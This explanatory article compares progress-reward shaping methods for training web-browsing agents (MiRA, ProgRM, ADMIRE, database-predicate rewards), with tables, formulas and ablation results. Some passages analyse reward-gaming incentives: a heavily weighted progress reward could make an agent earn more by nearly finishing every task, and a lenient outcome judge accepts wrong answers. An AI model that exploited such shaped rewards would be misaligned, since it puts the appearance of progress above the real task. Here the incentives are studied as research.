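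The last stretch always runs to the end of the attempt, even if the checker marks the final subgoal complete earlier. In the March paper's example, a nine-step attempt completes its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6. The label is 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4, then rises gradually to 1 at step 9. This gives the agent a reason to continue through any final checks and submit its answer.

ProgRM's labels do not change between key steps. The table applies both rules to attempt B at the lobster-tail task, in which the agent opens the wrong article before succeeding. Both columns use the same three milestones (searching, opening the right article and voting) so that they differ only in the rule.

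| Step | Action | Stepwise label | Gain | Interpolated label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Searches | 0.33 | +0.33 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| B2 | Opens a different article | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 | +0.11 |
| B3 | Goes back | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 | +0.11 |
| B4 | Opens the right article | 0.67 | +0.33 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| B5 | Scrolls down | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| B6 | Presses thumbs up | 1.00 | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.17 |

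Interpolation rewards opening the wrong article as much as opening the right one. Between consecutive milestones, MiRA's rule is the same as the older t/T label, so it also tends to reward wasted steps. But it gives the agent some feedback there, while stepwise labels give none. This helps when the intermediate steps are necessary, such as scrolling down to find the voting button.

Wang and colleagues limit the harm from rewarding wasted steps by filtering the attempts used for the critic's initial training. They keep only successes of fewer than 15 steps and drop any in which the agent repeats an action more than five times. The remaining attempts contain less waste, and the critic averages over many attempts.

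However, the critic never trains on failed attempts. If a mistake leads to a page that successful agents never visit, the critic has to extrapolate how much progress that page represents.

### A reward without the guarantee

MiRA uses the potential critic, P, alongside a value critic, V. The value critic estimates the chance of success from the current state and learns only from final outcomes. The shaped reward is

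r′ = r + α(P(s′) − P(s))

where r is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and α, the weight on progress, is 0.3. If an action raises the estimated progress from 0.4 to 0.6, for instance, the agent receives an extra 0.06.

The policy then trains towards a target for each recorded action:

A = λ(r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)) + (1 − λ)(G − V(s))

Here G is the discounted sum of the shaped rewards actually received from that step to the end of the attempt. λ sets the balance between the part with G and the part with V(s′), which uses the value critic's estimate for the next page. Training makes the action more likely than it was under an earlier version of the policy if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

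The shaping theorem doesn't apply to MiRA because the progress reward leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.9 in these experiments. In the November version, Wang and colleagues give a second reason: the value critic is trained without the progress rewards, although G includes them. In ordinary shaping, a value critic trained on the shaped reward would include future progress rewards in its estimate, and subtracting that estimate would remove them from the target. In MiRA they stay in the target and raise it near the start of an attempt, when most of the progress lies ahead, whether or not the recorded actions were good choices.

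The March version was less clear about this. It said the method followed a practical form of shaping instead of the classical one, and that such methods relax the guarantee. But it also said the potential critic "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion", because the value critic still learned from success alone. That argument doesn't work, since the policy trains on a target that contains both. The November version withdraws the argument and says the progress reward can change what the agent learns.

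Keeping the two critics separate improved the agent's success rate. In a controlled comparison, the agent reached 36.4% when the value critic was trained on outcomes alone and 32.8% when it was trained on shaped rewards. Without any progress reward, it reached 30.9%.

### What the subgoals added

MiRA raised the score of Gemma3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 of WebArena's 812 tasks, set on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. Most of the gain came before any progress reward was added, as the table shows. WebRL is an earlier method that trains on outcomes and, like MiRA, creates new practice tasks from the agent's failures.

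| Gemma3-12B | WebArena-Lite | Full WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.4% | |
| After imitating successful attempts | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| WebRL | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

Imitation accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 points. The fairest measure of what MiRA adds is its lead over WebRL when both use the same model, starting point and training budget. That lead is 7.9 points on WebArena-Lite and 6.4 on the full set, or about 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors if the results are treated as independent. The full set therefore gives much better evidence that MiRA improves on WebRL, though it doesn't show how well the method would work on other sites.

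Removing the potential critic alone lowered MiRA's success rate to about 35%, close to WebRL's. This supports the idea that the progress reward made the difference, though other parts mattered nearly as much. When the researchers set λ to 1, so that the target relied on the value critic and not G, the success rate fell to around 25% early in training and recovered only to about 37%. The value critic was inaccurate at first, and the policy trained on its errors.

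The advantage was smaller with Llama 3.1-8B, where MiRA scored 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%. The WebRL paper had reported 42.4% for that model in its own tests, after more rounds of training.

MiRA also changed how the agent failed. Gemma got stuck repeating itself in about 33% of attempts after imitation and about 21% after MiRA, but stopping with a wrong result became more common, reaching 31%. Wang and colleagues see this as progress because the agent now gets to the end of the task. They also partly attribute the wrong results to the model that judged outcomes during training, which often accepted an attempt because it ended on the right page, without checking the answer. A better progress reward can't correct that mistake, since it only helps the agent reach the page.

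The weight on progress had to be about right:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

The earlier example of partial credit suggests why too much weight could hurt. It compared a policy that always stopped just short of the goal with a second that sometimes reached it. If we ignore the discount, the second policy earns more if it succeeds at least 17% of the time when α is 0.3, or at least 34% of the time when α is 0.8. Gemma's success rate was 31% when reinforcement learning began, so at the higher weight an agent like this could earn more by nearly finishing every task.

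Wang and colleagues say they chose the weight on held-out validation tasks. But every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, the size of the entire test set. If they tuned the weight on the test set, the 43.0% may be slightly too high. This would affect the result on the full set less, because four fifths of its tasks are not in WebArena-Lite.

Selecting the training data had as large an effect as choosing the weight. The researchers kept only the recorded steps that were neither very predictable nor very surprising under the current policy. In the same kind of controlled test, this gave 36.4%, compared with 29.1% when they used all the recorded steps.

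Subgoals can also help without training. In the March paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through its own list of subgoals during the task, checking after each step which ones it had completed. This raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.0% to 32.1%.

MiRA's comparison with commercial models needs the same caution as ADMIRE's. The strongest commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and the researchers note that newer models came out while they were working. MiRA's 43.0% shows how much a small model can gain from this kind of training, but not that small models can compete with the leading systems of late 2026.

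One full training run took about 580 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 6,000. The finished agent doesn't need the subgoals or the critics, so running it takes no more compute than running an agent trained with WebRL.

### Reading progress from the database

Both methods estimate progress from what the agent did or what appeared on the screen. A program with access to the site's database can check directly what has changed. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 artificial websites, including shops, banks and government services. A language model generates each site, including its 15 to 30 pages, database and tasks.

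Each task comes with several conditions, called predicates, that are either true or false. For the Oslo flight, one predicate might be that the form contains a valid date and another that the database contains a booking to Oslo. Progress is the weighted share of predicates that are true:

Ψ(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ

where φᵢ is 1 if predicate i is true and 0 if it is false, and wᵢ is its weight. The agent receives a reward for success and for any rise in Ψ. It loses a little at every step, and more if it tries to make a change that the site's rules forbid. Unlike ADMIRE's count of milestones, Ψ can fall, so an agent that deletes its own booking loses the credit for making it.

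These checks are only as reliable as the site. Before repairs, the generated sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links or prices that differed from page to page, and the agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules and language models to find and repair the defects, which made 94.8% of the tasks possible. This took an average of 18 minutes per site, or about 150 hours for all 500 if done one after another.

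They then trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on sites it had not seen. It completed 58.7% of tasks with the progress reward and 42.6% with only a reward for success. This 16-point gain is much larger than ADMIRE's or MiRA's. Accurate checks may be part of the reason, but such a small agent, without a language model's knowledge of how websites work, also has more to gain from extra guidance. Success fell even further, to 38.5%, when they left out the check that tasks were possible instead of the progress reward.

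*ViStep-RL*, from November 2026, computes progress from a graph of evidence instead of a database. In its experiments, rewarding changes in progress improved results by 3.2 points over rewarding the level of progress. This fits the corridor example, in which an agent rewarded for its level could gain by waiting. ADMIRE still rewards the level in failed attempts.

Database checks work where the researchers control the site, as Gur and colleagues did with their practice booking form. An airline won't give outside developers access to its booking records, and a phone app may keep its data on a company's servers. In these cases, researchers can build an imitation of the service or judge progress from the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that training on their artificial sites also improved results on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, so an imitation can be useful even when the agent will work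 elsewhere.

### Routes that the milestones leave out

In MiRA's own test, 40% of the successes missed at least one subgoal, which supports the objection by Hao and colleagues and Shang and colleagues that milestones can leave out valid routes.

The harm depends on how the method uses the list. Suppose an agent reaches the lobster article through a saved link instead of a search, then presses the wrong button and fails. ADMIRE checks the milestones in order, so without the search, every step counts as zero progress, including opening the right article. MiRA checks each subgoal separately, so the agent would lose only the search subgoal's share.

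The outcome reward favours successful attempts over failed ones, whatever route they took, but once every attempt succeeds, only the milestones distinguish them. Suppose half the attempts follow ADMIRE's list and earn 1.24 at each of three steps, while the other half succeed by a different three-step route and earn 1.00 per step. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every step on the list an advantage of +1 and every step on the other route −1. The agent therefore learns to abandon a route that works. The decaying milestone weight doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

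That may not matter if the listed route is just as good, but an agent that knows only one route has no alternative when a site changes.

ADMIRE revises the list of milestones. In a note-deletion task, agents trained with a fixed list often reached the first two of four milestones but rarely the last two, because they had drifted away from the listed route. Agents trained with a revised list continued to reach all four. But each task still has only one list, and GPT-4o changes it only for a better route, so an equally good alternative never earns milestone credit. ProgRM handles that case better because it uses separate recipes.

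Checking the state of the site avoids much of the problem, because a booking in the database looks the same however the agent made it. This works only if every valid route must satisfy each predicate. Zhang and colleagues intend their predicates to be necessary conditions, but they include visits to pages they consider required. If one of those pages turns out to be unnecessary, an agent that finds a shortcut past it loses credit.
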